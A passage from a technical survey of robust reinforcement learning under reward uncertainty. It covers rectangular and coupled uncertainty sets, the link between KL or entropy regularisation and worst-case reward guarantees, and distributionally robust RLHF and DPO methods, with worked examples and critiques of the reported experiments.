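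These theorems do not rule out other methods for particular coupled sets. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the original hardness proof needs a set defined by many linear constraints, which a single lp ball does not have. They write such a ball as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error budget among the state-action pairs, so the adversary first divides the budget and then solves a rectangular problem. The resulting policy-evaluation algorithm beat brute-force search in their tests. They call these problems "potentially tractable", which is weaker than a proof that an efficient method exists.

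Coupled sets are attractive for statistical reasons too. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier

Most of these difficulties disappear when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The value of a policy is ⟨η^π, r⟩, which is linear in r. The adversary cannot change the occupancy measure η^π, whereas changing a transition probability in one state changes how often the agent visits every state it may reach later. Finding the worst reward for a fixed policy means minimising a linear function over U, which is easy when U is a ball or a polytope, whether or not it is rectangular.

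Linearity also simplifies the search for the best policy. For every policy that bases its actions on the whole history of states and actions, there is a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, with the same occupancy measure. The two policies have the same value under every reward in U, and therefore the same worst case. When U is compact (closed and bounded), we can therefore restrict the search to stationary policies.

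If U is also convex, the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter:

max over π of min over r in U of ⟨η^π, r⟩ = min over r in U of max over π of ⟨η^π, r⟩.

This follows from the minimax theorem, because the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope and the value is linear in each argument. U therefore contains a reward function under which no policy earns more than the best worst-case value, so the equilibrium test from the three-response example can always confirm an optimal policy. U can be assumed convex because adding weighted averages of its rewards does not change any policy's lowest value.

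For an ensemble of K reward functions, the problem becomes a linear program. We choose an occupancy measure η and a number V, and maximise V subject to V ≤ ⟨η, r_i⟩ for each of the K members. In a small decision process, this gives the exact worst case over the ensemble without the extra pessimism of the minimum rule.

When rewards are coupled, the best policy can depend on where episodes start. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and an unknown number t between 0 and 1 that affects both states. Only the first reward counts.

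| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 − t | −1 |
| State 2 | 0 | 2t − 1 |

If every episode starts in state 2, the best policy in that state is to always take action 1, which guarantees a reward of 0. Suppose instead that half the episodes start in each state. In state 1 the policy should always take action 1, which gives a low reward when t is high. Action 2 in state 2 gives a high reward in that case, so it offsets the low reward in state 1. Mixing the two actions equally in state 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always taking action 1 guarantees 0.

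The easy results also depend on knowing the transitions. If both are uncertain and the reward may depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even for an s-rectangular convex polytope. (ChatGPT found the proof, which Grand-Clément includes in the notes.)

### Three penalties

For lp balls, the worst-case value is always the learned value minus a penalty. The derivation is the dual-norm calculation for a single prompt, with the occupancy measure in place of the response probabilities. Let q be the dual exponent, so that 1/p + 1/q = 1, let η(s) be the total occupancy of state s, and let π_s be the vector of action probabilities there. Gadot and colleagues compare the penalties for the three kinds of set:

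| Set | Penalty | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Σ η(s, a) · δ(s, a) | 1 |
| s-rectangular | Σ η(s) · δ(s) · ‖π_s‖_q | 0.71 |
| Coupled | δ · ‖η‖_q | 0.5 |

The example has two equally visited states with two actions each, a uniform policy, and l2 balls of radius 1. We normalise the occupancy to add up to one, which makes it 1/4 for each state-action pair. In the (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary lowers all four rewards by 1. In the s-rectangular set, it has a budget of length 1 in each state and lowers both rewards there by 1/√2. In the coupled set, a single budget of length 1 covers all four pairs, so each reward falls by 1/2. (Without normalisation, all three penalties would be larger by the factor 1/(1 − γ).)

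The s-rectangular set in the example is the smallest one that contains the coupled ball, so running the robust Bellman recursion on the coupled ball would give a penalty of 0.71 instead of the correct 0.5.

For the coupled ball, the adversary's best reward function is

r(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − δ · (η(s, a)/‖η‖_q)^(q−1).

With p = 2, the reduction is proportional to the occupancy, so the adversary lowers the reward most at the state-action pairs the policy visits most often. As p approaches 1, the reduction concentrates on the most visited pair, and for p = ∞ it is δ everywhere.

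The (s,a)-rectangular penalty is equivalent to subtracting a fixed allowance from each reward, so it never gives a reason to randomise. The s-rectangular penalty falls when the policy spreads its choices across the actions in a state. The coupled penalty falls when the policy spreads its visits over all state-action pairs, and Gadot and colleagues call training with this penalty "frequency regularisation".

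*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) derives the best policy for the s-rectangular case. In each state, the policy takes only actions whose value exceeds the state's worst-case value, each with probability proportional to its excess raised to the power p − 1. This explains the split of about 69% and 31% between A and B that we found for the l2 ball (p = 2) with δ = 0.4 in the three-response example. The worst-case value there is 0.635, which A exceeds by 0.365 and B by 0.165, while C is below it. For the l1 ball, p = 1 and the power is zero, which gives the even splits.

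### What coupling assumes

The gap between the s-rectangular and coupled penalties grows with the number of states. Suppose the policy visits n states equally often and ‖π_s‖₂ has the same value c in each of them. With radius δ in every state, the s-rectangular l2 penalty is

n · (1/n) · δ · c = δc.

The coupled penalty is δ times the square root of n · (c/n)², which is δc/√n. The s-rectangular penalty is therefore √n times as large, or 100 times as large with 10,000 states. When the policy spends nearly all its time in one state, the two penalties are almost equal.

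This comparison uses the same δ for both sets, but δ limits the error in each state for the s-rectangular set and the total error across all states for the coupled ball. If every state can have an error of length δ at once, the coupled ball needs a radius of δ√n to contain all the possibilities. Its penalty is then δ√n · ‖η‖₂, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is never smaller than the s-rectangular penalty. The saving of √n comes entirely from assuming a smaller total error, and a developer needs evidence for that assumption.

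Kumar, Gupta and colleagues argue for non-rectangular uncertainty sets because extreme errors rarely occur in every state at once. In high dimensions, nearly all of a box's volume lies near its corners, outside the inscribed ball. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the box. But comparing volumes overstates how much rectangularity loosens a certificate, which depends on how far the set extends in the direction of η. In that direction, the box extends at most √n times as far as the ball.

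The corners are also more likely for a trained policy than their volume suggests. Suppose each prompt has two equally good responses whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. For a policy fixed in advance, these errors mostly cancel across prompts. The greedy policy picks the higher-scoring response, so its score at every prompt is too high by 0.56σ on average. Averaging over more prompts does not reduce this bias, because it has the same direction at every prompt.

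### Training and experiments with coupled sets

With the coupled penalty, changing the policy in one state changes the penalty in all the others, so an algorithm can no longer improve the policy in each state separately. Gadot and colleagues use gradient steps instead. At each step, they calculate the worst-case reward function for the current policy from the formula above, evaluate the policy under that reward in the usual way, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises its value. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that after k steps the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the best achievable one is at most proportional to 1/k.

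Their first experiment used random decision processes with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. For a range of radii, they trained one policy against an s-rectangular l2 set and another against a coupled l2 ball. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution centred on the training reward, with correlated errors, and recorded each policy's average over the worst 5% of draws. The coupled policy did better on this measure and was less sensitive to the choice of radius.

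The test favours the coupled set by design. Value is linear in the rewards, so with normally distributed rewards a policy's value is also normally distributed. The average of its worst 5% is

⟨η, r̂⟩ − 2.06 · √(ηᵀΣη),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. If the errors were uncorrelated and equally large, the second term would be exactly the coupled l2 penalty. The result therefore confirms that a penalty of roughly the right form works well, without showing that errors in learned rewards have this form. The researchers also gave both sets the same numerical radius, which makes the s-rectangular set much larger, and their settings list a single random seed.

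The second experiment tested an approximate version on two simulated control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and in Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forward. The researchers penalised gentle acceleration in the first task and staying near the centre line in the second, then changed the size of the penalised range after training. They compared their method, frequency regularisation, with plain PPO and with domain randomisation, which trains on many variations of the reward. Over ten seeds, frequency regularisation performed best when the range was far from its training value.

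It also beat plain PPO under the unchanged reward, which Gadot and colleagues attribute to a general benefit of regularisation. Some of the improvement under changed rewards may have the same cause. In these tasks, a neural network estimates the occupancy measure, so the exact formula for the worst case no longer gives a certificate.

### Prompts as states

With prompts as the states, Wang and colleagues' set is s-rectangular because it has a separate radius δ for every prompt. A policy's worst-case value is therefore its worst-case value on each prompt, averaged over prompts. Limiting the average distance over prompts instead would give a coupled set, because a larger error on one prompt would leave less room for error on the others.

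Suppose two prompts are equally common, and on both of them responses A, B and C have learned rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The policy is greedy on the first prompt and splits evenly between A and B on the second, so its learned value is 0.95. We use l1 balls and δ = 0.4.

- With a radius of 0.4 per prompt, the worst-case values are 0.6 and 0.7, and the policy's worst case is 0.65.
- With an average radius of 0.4, the adversary can spend everything on the first prompt and lower A's score there by 0.8. The worst case is 0.55.
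- The smallest s-rectangular set containing the second set allows an error of 0.8 on both prompts at once. The worst case over it is 0.35.

Here the coupled set gives a lower guarantee than a rectangular set with the same δ, because it allows every error the rectangular set allows and others too. Coupling makes a certificate less pessimistic only if it rules out errors that the rectangular set allows.

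Tests of reward models on held-out comparisons usually measure average accuracy over many prompts. Such tests may support a limit δ on the average error, but a limit for every prompt is a much stronger claim. Calculating the worst case separately for each prompt from the average limit doesn't solve this, because with N equally common prompts, the error on any one of them could be Nδ, and the separate calculation would allow that error on all of them at once.

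Wang and colleagues also prove that if the policy can choose its response probabilities freely for each prompt, it is optimal overall exactly when it is optimal on almost every prompt. They prove this for worst-case regret, and the same reasoning holds for worst-case value. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the per-prompt solutions as directions for training to approximate. Sharing parameters affects only the search for the best policy. For a given language model and a fixed radius per prompt, the worst-case value still splits exactly by prompt.

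The reward model shares its parameters across prompts too, so its errors are correlated. A rectangular certificate remains valid because it holds for every combination of errors within the limits, correlated or not. However, the correlation may make the certificate too cautious, depending on the kind of error. Suppose the reward model's only error is to give too much or too little credit for length, by an unknown amount of up to 0.1 per 100 words. Answers from π0 are always 200 words long, and those from the trained policy are always 350. The true gain over π0 is then at most 0.15 lower than the learned gain.

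An (s,a)-rectangular set that contains these errors lets the adversary lower the score of every long answer by 0.35 and raise the score of every short answer by 0.20, which changes the gap between them by 0.55. The smallest s-rectangular set requires the same credit per word for all answers to a prompt but lets it vary between prompts. With this set the gap changes by 0.15, the same as with the true coupled set, because the policy lengthens its answers to every prompt and the adversary would choose the same error each time. The s-rectangular set would be too pessimistic only if the policy lengthened its answers to some prompts and shortened them for others.

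## Policy regularisation as protection against reward error

For a norm ball around the learned rewards, a policy's worst-case value is its value under the learned rewards minus a penalty that depends on the policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that every s-rectangular reward set has such a penalty when the transition probabilities are known. Using a penalty like this is called regularisation, and the KL penalty in RLHF is an example. If reward sets and penalties are interchangeable, ordinary KL-penalised training may already protect a policy against some set of reward errors that nobody chose.

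### From a reward set to a penalty

Let g(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) be the amount by which the learned reward overestimates a possible reward r, and let G_s be the set of overestimates that the uncertainty set allows in state s. In the robust Bellman recursion, the adversary's choice in state s affects only the average overestimate ⟨π_s, g⟩. The recursion therefore becomes

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′)] − Ω_s(π_s),

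where Ω_s(π_s) = max over g in G_s of ⟨π_s, g⟩.

This is the ordinary recursion with a penalty Ω_s, the largest average overestimate that the set G_s allows. The penalty is the support function of G_s.

The set does not have to be a ball. For example, the two models in the earlier ensemble score A and B at (1.0, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.0). If r̂ is the mean of the two models, the possible overestimates are (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3), and the penalty is 0.3 · |π(A) − π(B)|. A policy that chooses A and B equally often has no penalty, while one that always gives the same answer has a penalty of 0.3.

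For an l2 ball of radius δ_s in each state, Ω_s is the penalty δ_s‖π_s‖₂. Derman and colleagues also want to reuse existing convergence theory for regularised decision processes, which requires the penalty to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. The l2 penalty satisfies this condition on probability vectors, so policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges as fast as it does in an ordinary decision process. The worst-case formula also holds for l1 and l∞ balls, but their penalties have flat stretches, so this convergence theory does not apply directly.

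### Evaluating and training a policy with the penalty

The penalty saves time because it replaces a numerical search with a formula. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, reports timings on a 5-by-5 grid where an agent looks for one of two rewarding squares. Evaluating the uniform policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solved a minimisation problem at every update, and both methods gave the same values. Evaluation with no protection took 0.008 seconds. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and between 98 and 119 seconds with the robust method.

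The ratio of 2,740 between the two evaluation times probably overstates the time saved when only the reward has errors. The test also allowed errors in the transition probabilities, whose worst case changes with each update because it depends on the current value estimates. The worst-case reward for a fixed policy does not depend on those estimates, so a robust method that dealt only with reward errors could compute it once per state and reuse it.

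For training, the researchers derive the gradient of the worst-case value for l2 balls:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · (q(s, a) − δ_s · π(a|s)/‖π_s‖₂)].

The average is over state-action pairs, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure. Here q(s, a) is the learned reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state, and the subtracted term is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. Training needs samples only from the known environment, whereas some earlier robust methods drew samples from every model in the uncertainty set, so the set had to be finite.

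Under the best policy for the three-response example with δ = 0.4, A and B have equal scores after the subtraction, so training does not move probability between them.

### The reward errors behind a KL penalty

To go from a penalty to a reward set, take a single prompt and write the KL penalty as an average over the policy's responses:

β · KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ_y π(y) · β log(π(y)/π0(y)).

Subtracting this penalty has the same effect on the policy's value as lowering the score of each response y by β log(π(y)/π0(y)). Scores fall for responses that training has made more likely and rise for those it has made less likely.

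Suppose there are two responses, with π0 uniform and π = (0.9, 0.1). The adversary lowers the first reward by β log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59β and raises the second by β log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61β. The policy's average loss is 0.9 × 0.59β − 0.1 × 1.61β = 0.37β, which equals the KL penalty.

More than one reward set has this as its worst case for π. Derman and colleagues use the set in which

g(y) ≤ β log(π(y)/π0(y)) for every response y.

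Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a larger set, in which

Σ_y π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Both sets allow the true reward to exceed the learned reward by any amount, but they limit overestimates differently. In the two-response example, the first set requires the reward model to have underestimated the second response by at least 1.61β. It therefore excludes r̂, the case where the learned reward has no error. The second set includes r̂ and allows a gradual trade-off. For example, the first response can be overestimated by 0.3β if the second is underestimated by at least 0.43β.

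Both sets depend on π0 and β, but the first also depends on the current policy. The second set is the union of the first over all policies. If g satisfies the second condition, the numbers π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β) add up to at most one, so some policy gives every response at least that much probability. Derman and colleagues' set for that policy then contains g.

One inequality shows why the second set gives a guarantee. Because the logarithm is concave, every policy π and every vector of overestimates g satisfy

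⟨π, g⟩ − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β Σ_y π(y) · log[π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β)/π(y)] ≤ β log Σ_y π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β).

For any g in the set, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the policy's average overestimate is at most its KL penalty. The true value is then at least ⟨π, r̂⟩ − β · KL(π ‖ π0), and it equals this bound for the adversary's best choice, g(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)). The KL penalty is therefore the support function of a fixed, s-rectangular set, and KL-penalised training maximises the worst-case value over that set.

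In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy (53%, 36% and 11%) has a learned value of 0.84 and a KL penalty of 0.08, so its guaranteed value is 0.76. The adversary lowers A's reward by 0.24 and B's by 0.04 and raises C's by 0.56, so all three responses have a reward of 0.76. No other policy can then get a higher reward, so this one passes the equilibrium test and is optimal. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the rewards are equalised in this way in general for the optimal KL-penalised policy, and use this result to check policies they trained in a small grid world.

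### Entropy penalties

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have no reference policy and instead reward the policy for being random. The usual measure is the Shannon entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). Others use a Tsallis entropy, here (1 − Σ π(y)²)/2, which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. Derman and colleagues show that the corresponding adversary changes each reward by β log(1/π(y)) for Shannon entropy and by β(1 − π(y))/2 for Tsallis entropy. The reward set contains these changed rewards and all higher ones.

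For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and a penalty of strength β, the adversary's changes are:

| Penalty | First reward | Second reward | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the uniform policy | −0.59β | +1.61β | −0.37β |
| Shannon entropy | +0.11β | +2.30β | +0.33β |
| Tsallis entropy | +0.05β | +0.45β | +0.09β |

With either entropy, the adversary never lowers a reward. The resulting guarantee therefore applies only if the reward model has underestimated every response, whereas over-optimisation is caused by overestimation. With two actions, the Shannon entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ only by the constant β log 2, so they train the same policy, but this constant determines which reward errors the guarantee covers.

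Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analyse Shannon entropy with β = 1. In the one-step case with n actions, their set contains the rewards for which log Σ_a exp(g(a)) is at most the adversary's budget ε. The same inequality as before, without π0, gives a worst-case value of ⟨π, r̂⟩ + H(π) − ε. Their theorem refers to a positive budget, but with finitely many actions this value equals the entropy objective only when ε = 0. A budget of log n gives the KL penalty from the uniform policy. Over many steps, the condition applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the set depends on the policy, and larger errors in one state leave less of the budget for errors in others.

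Brekelmans and colleagues object to leaving out the reference policy, π0. Without it, at a budget of zero, the set excludes the original reward, and strengthening the penalty makes the set smaller. When the condition includes π0, the set always contains the original reward and grows with β, as one would expect of a stronger penalty.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with an entropy bonus did well under the adversary's reward, r̂ − log π, while policies from standard training did not. But a policy's average of r̂ − log π is its expected reward plus its entropy, which is what training with the bonus maximises. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm optimised its objective but provides no evidence about the errors of a learned reward model.

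### An adversary with a price instead of a set

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result in which the adversary may choose any bounded reward function but pays a price for departing from r̂. For any convex penalty Ω on the occupancy measure η,

max over η of [⟨η, r̂⟩ − βΩ(η)] = min over r of [max over η of ⟨η, r⟩ + βΩ\*((r̂ − r)/β)].

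Here Ω\* is the convex conjugate of the policy penalty Ω, and it gives the corresponding penalty on reward changes. The result covers KL and entropy penalties as well as some objectives for imitating an expert. The policy that maximises the left-hand side is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward function.

For soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, the researchers measure the penalty as a KL divergence from the uniform policy π0. In the one-step case, the error term is β · (Σ_y π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β) − 1). It grows exponentially with the overestimates g, and it is zero or negative exactly for the rewards in the set defined by Brekelmans and colleagues.

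Derman and colleagues point out that a penalty on the whole occupancy measure does not lead to a Bellman recursion, so the result of Husain and colleagues does not by itself provide a dynamic programming method. That result also describes only the optimal policy, whereas a certificate has to apply to the policy that training produces. The inequality for the KL penalty, however, holds for every policy.

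### Whether KL-penalised training is already certified

KL-penalised training produces a valid lower bound on the policy's true value. If the true reward r* lies in the set of rewards described by Brekelmans and colleagues, the policy's true value is at least its value under the learned reward minus its KL penalty. This bound has the form of a certificate, and a developer can calculate it from quantities that training already records.

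One objection to the set that Derman and colleagues use is that it depends on the policy. Each training update changes the condition, and two policies' worst cases refer to different reward functions. The objection does not apply to the larger set, because π0 and β determine it before training starts.

The more serious problem is that the larger set excludes ordinary errors. Suppose again that A's score is 0.4 too high and the other scores are right. With a uniform π0, the sum in the condition is (exp(0.4/β) + 2)/3, which is greater than one for every β, so no penalty is strong enough to cover this error. At β = 0.5, the policy's true value is 0.63, well below the supposed guarantee of 0.76. For the set to allow an overestimate of 0.4 for A at this β, the reward model would also have to underestimate B and C, for example by 0.47 each.

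This happens because the set restricts how r̂ scores the reference policy. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so every g in the set has ⟨π0, g⟩ ≤ 0. The true reward must therefore give π0 at least as high a value as r̂ does. If we fix the zero point in the usual way, so that π0's average reward is zero under both r̂ and r*, then ⟨π0, g⟩ = 0. The only reward function left in the set is then r̂, at least for responses that π0 can produce, so the certificate applies only if the reward model is perfect on those responses.

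Using the set as it stands to bound the gain over π0 doesn't work either. In the two-response example, the adversary lowers π's value by 0.37β and raises π0's by 0.51β, so the gain falls by 0.88β. The adversary can reduce the gain further by raising the second response's reward more, since π0 gives that response more often than π does. The set doesn't limit such increases, so the guaranteed gain is minus infinity.

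The set also does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. Two reward models with identical scores get the same set, even if one learned from 2,000 comparisons and the other from 300,000. Developers choose β mainly by what works in training, and the values can be small. Coste and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best in most of their PPO runs. At that value, if training has made a response a thousand times more likely, the adversary lowers its score by only 0.07. The formal guarantee still holds, but a single reward model needed a much larger penalty to prevent over-optimisation, so a developer cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether over-optimisation will occur.

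The inequality behind the guarantee can still provide a useful certificate if we keep its right-hand side instead of requiring it to be zero or less. When r̂ and r* both give π0 an average reward of zero,

true gain ≥ learned gain − β · KL(π ‖ π0) − β log Σ_y π0(y) · exp(g(y)/β).

The last term is an allowance for reward error. The allowance from Husain and colleagues is never smaller, so substituting it gives a valid but weaker bound. In the example with β = 0.5, the learned gain is 0.175 and the KL penalty is 0.078. After we adjust the zero points, A's overestimate of 0.4 becomes errors of 0.27 for A and −0.13 for each of B and C, and the allowance is 0.038. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.06, compared with a true gain of 0.095.

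To use this certificate, a developer needs an upper bound on the allowance. The allowance depends on the reward model's errors on responses from π0. These responses are much like the reward model's training data, so evidence about these errors is easier to collect than evidence about errors on the trained policy's responses. However, the exponential gives great weight to rare, large overestimates, which a test on a limited sample can easily miss. If the overestimates have a heavy enough tail under π0, the allowance is infinite and the KL penalty provides no guarantee.

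## Robust training against shifts in prompts and preference data

The allowance in the KL certificate depends on how well the reward model scores responses from π0. A reward model that scores them well on its training data may do worse when users send other kinds of prompts or have other preferences. Distributionally robust optimisation can also guard against this. The adversary then changes how often each prompt or comparison occurs, instead of changing the rewards.

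### The robust losses

Let D0 be the distribution of the training comparisons, in which y_w won and y_l lost. Ordinary reward-model training minimises the average loss over D0. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, minimise the worst average over nearby distributions:

min over r of [ max over D with TV(D, D0) ≤ ρ of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] ].

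TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. We write ρ for this radius because it measures a change in the data, whereas δ measures reward error.

The policy step similarly maximises the lowest value that the usual KL-penalised objective can take when an adversary reweights the prompts. The learned reward r̂ stays fixed, so this step protects against an unfavourable mix of prompts but not against errors in r̂.

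Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the optimal KL-penalised policy satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract two rewards, so the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats β log(π/π0) as the implicit reward of the policy π, where π0 is the reference policy. Robust DPO minimises the worst-case average DPO loss over a set of distributions close to the training distribution. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with Wasserstein and KL sets, in methods called WDPO and KLDPO.

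### One training step

Mandal and colleagues train the reward model by repeating four steps.

1. Sample a batch of n comparisons and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must add up to one and lie within total variation ρ of equal weights.
3. Average the gradients of the losses using these weights.
4. Move the reward model's parameters a small step against the averaged gradient.

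For total variation, the adversary solves step 2 by moving a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

Suppose a batch has five comparisons, in which the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The losses are 0.05, 0.13, 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31, with an average of 0.50. At ρ = 0.2, all of the first comparison's weight moves to the last, whose weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the weighted average loss rises to 0.75. If an annotator mislabelled the last comparison, robust training doubles the influence of the mistake.

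The adversary can also change how often each response wins. In the running example, A should beat C in 69% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.8. If the data contain only this pair and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can choose any win rate from 59% to 79%, and the best robust score difference is 0.36. For A against B, where A wins 55% of the time, the best robust score difference is zero, so the reward model no longer prefers A. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) makes the related criticism that sets covering the whole joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels force training to guard against cases that hardly matter in practice, which may make it too conservative and slow its progress on the actual data.

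For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² steps, with batches of about 1/ε² comparisons, bring the expected robust loss within order ε of its minimum. They prove the same rates for robust DPO with log-linear policies.

The required batch size does not depend on how rare the hardest comparisons are, which cannot be right in general for total variation. Suppose one comparison in a million has a high loss. At ρ = 0.2, the adversary can raise its weight to 20%, but a batch of 1,000 will almost never include it, so training rarely encounters the worst case. The proof adapts a method that Levy and colleagues developed for chi-squared sets, which limit the average squared change in relative weight. A chi-squared set with the same radius would keep that comparison's weight below 0.1%.

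The theorem for policy training assumes that every prompt has a minimum probability and that the policies reached during training overlap with the optimal one. Under these assumptions, training needs only about log(1/ε) steps, but each step uses a batch of about 1/ε⁴ samples.

### Tests on new data

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons. The accuracies below are percentages with standard errors from five runs.

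| ρ | Average | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 |

The 0.6-point gain in the average at ρ = 0.2 is within the noise. The gain in reasoning is larger but still less than two standard errors, and the loss on hard chat prompts is clearer than either gain. The collapse at large ρ is unsurprising because at ρ = 1 each update depends only on the worst comparison in its batch.

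The researchers trained the policy using PPO with rescaled rewards instead of the algorithm in their theorem. At ρ = 0.1, the scores on two unfamiliar test sets rose from 66.9 to 68.1 and from 59.9 to 61.6. At ρ = 0.2, both scores were slightly below those of standard PPO.

Robust DPO did better than standard DPO. On MT Bench, one of these test sets, it scored 64.4 at ρ = 0.4, against 61.1 for standard DPO. On the other, the best ρ was 0.8, and at 1.0 the score fell below standard DPO's. The score also rose from 60.9 to 64.5 on test data from the training distribution. This gain may simply have come from concentrating on hard comparisons during training. Protection against shifts does not explain it, since ordinary training already targets the average loss on this distribution.

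### DRO-REBEL

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start from REBEL, a method that replaces PPO with a series of regressions. In each round, the current policy π_t writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model supplies the difference in their scores, Δr. The next policy minimises the average of

[ (1/h) · (log(π(y1|x)/π_t(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x)/π_t(y2|x))) − Δr ]²,

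where h is a step size. The loss is zero when the log-probability of y1 has risen relative to that of y2 by exactly h·Δr.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case average loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set around the sampled data. The Wasserstein algorithm approximates this by penalising losses that change quickly when the data change slightly. The chi-squared algorithm searches for a single number that determines the weights. The KL algorithm weights each sample in proportion to exp(loss/τ), with τ chosen by the developer. With τ = 1, the five losses above get weights of 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.40. The hardest comparison gets the same weight as under total variation, but all the others keep some weight too.

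The theory compares the policy parameters estimated from n samples per round with those that unlimited data would give. With d parameters, earlier analyses of robust DPO bounded the squared error by a multiple of √(d/n). Sahu and Wells prove a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for Wasserstein and KL sets and conjecture the same rate for chi-squared sets. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 0.1 and d/n is 0.01. Sahu and Wells also point out a gap in the earlier proofs, which established convergence for fixed parameters and then applied it to parameters chosen using the data.

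Sahu and Wells's conclusion that robustness carries no statistical penalty holds for the convergence rate, but the constant in their KL bound can be exponentially large in the maximum loss.

Two assumptions matter more for certification. The first is that errors in the reward differences average out to zero for every pair of responses. This excludes the systematic overestimates that cause over-optimisation. The second is a coverage condition, which requires the sampled pairs in every round to differ in every direction of the feature space. This becomes harder to satisfy as training concentrates the policy on a few responses.

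One experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and a reward that combined scores for anger and fear. Anger had a weight of 10% in training, and the tests varied this weight from 0% to 100%. The rewards of standard DPO and REBEL fell steadily as the weight moved away from 10%, while the chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL was the most stable.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on one set of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate set of human comparisons. They counted a "win" when training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

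| Method | Wins, 1 billion parameters | Wins, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| DRO-REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Robustness added 3.5 and 3.0 points to REBEL. These gains are for responses already in the dataset, but over-optimisation appears in the responses that the trained policy writes.

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) divide each response at words the model gave a low probability, then give more weight to the parts with high PPO losses. On the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 22.4% with a chi-squared set, but only to 18.8% with a KL set. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

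### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, return to an adversary that chooses the reward. They start from a weakness of DPO. If each response appears in only one comparison, widening the gap between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards always lowers the loss, so the gap can grow without limit.

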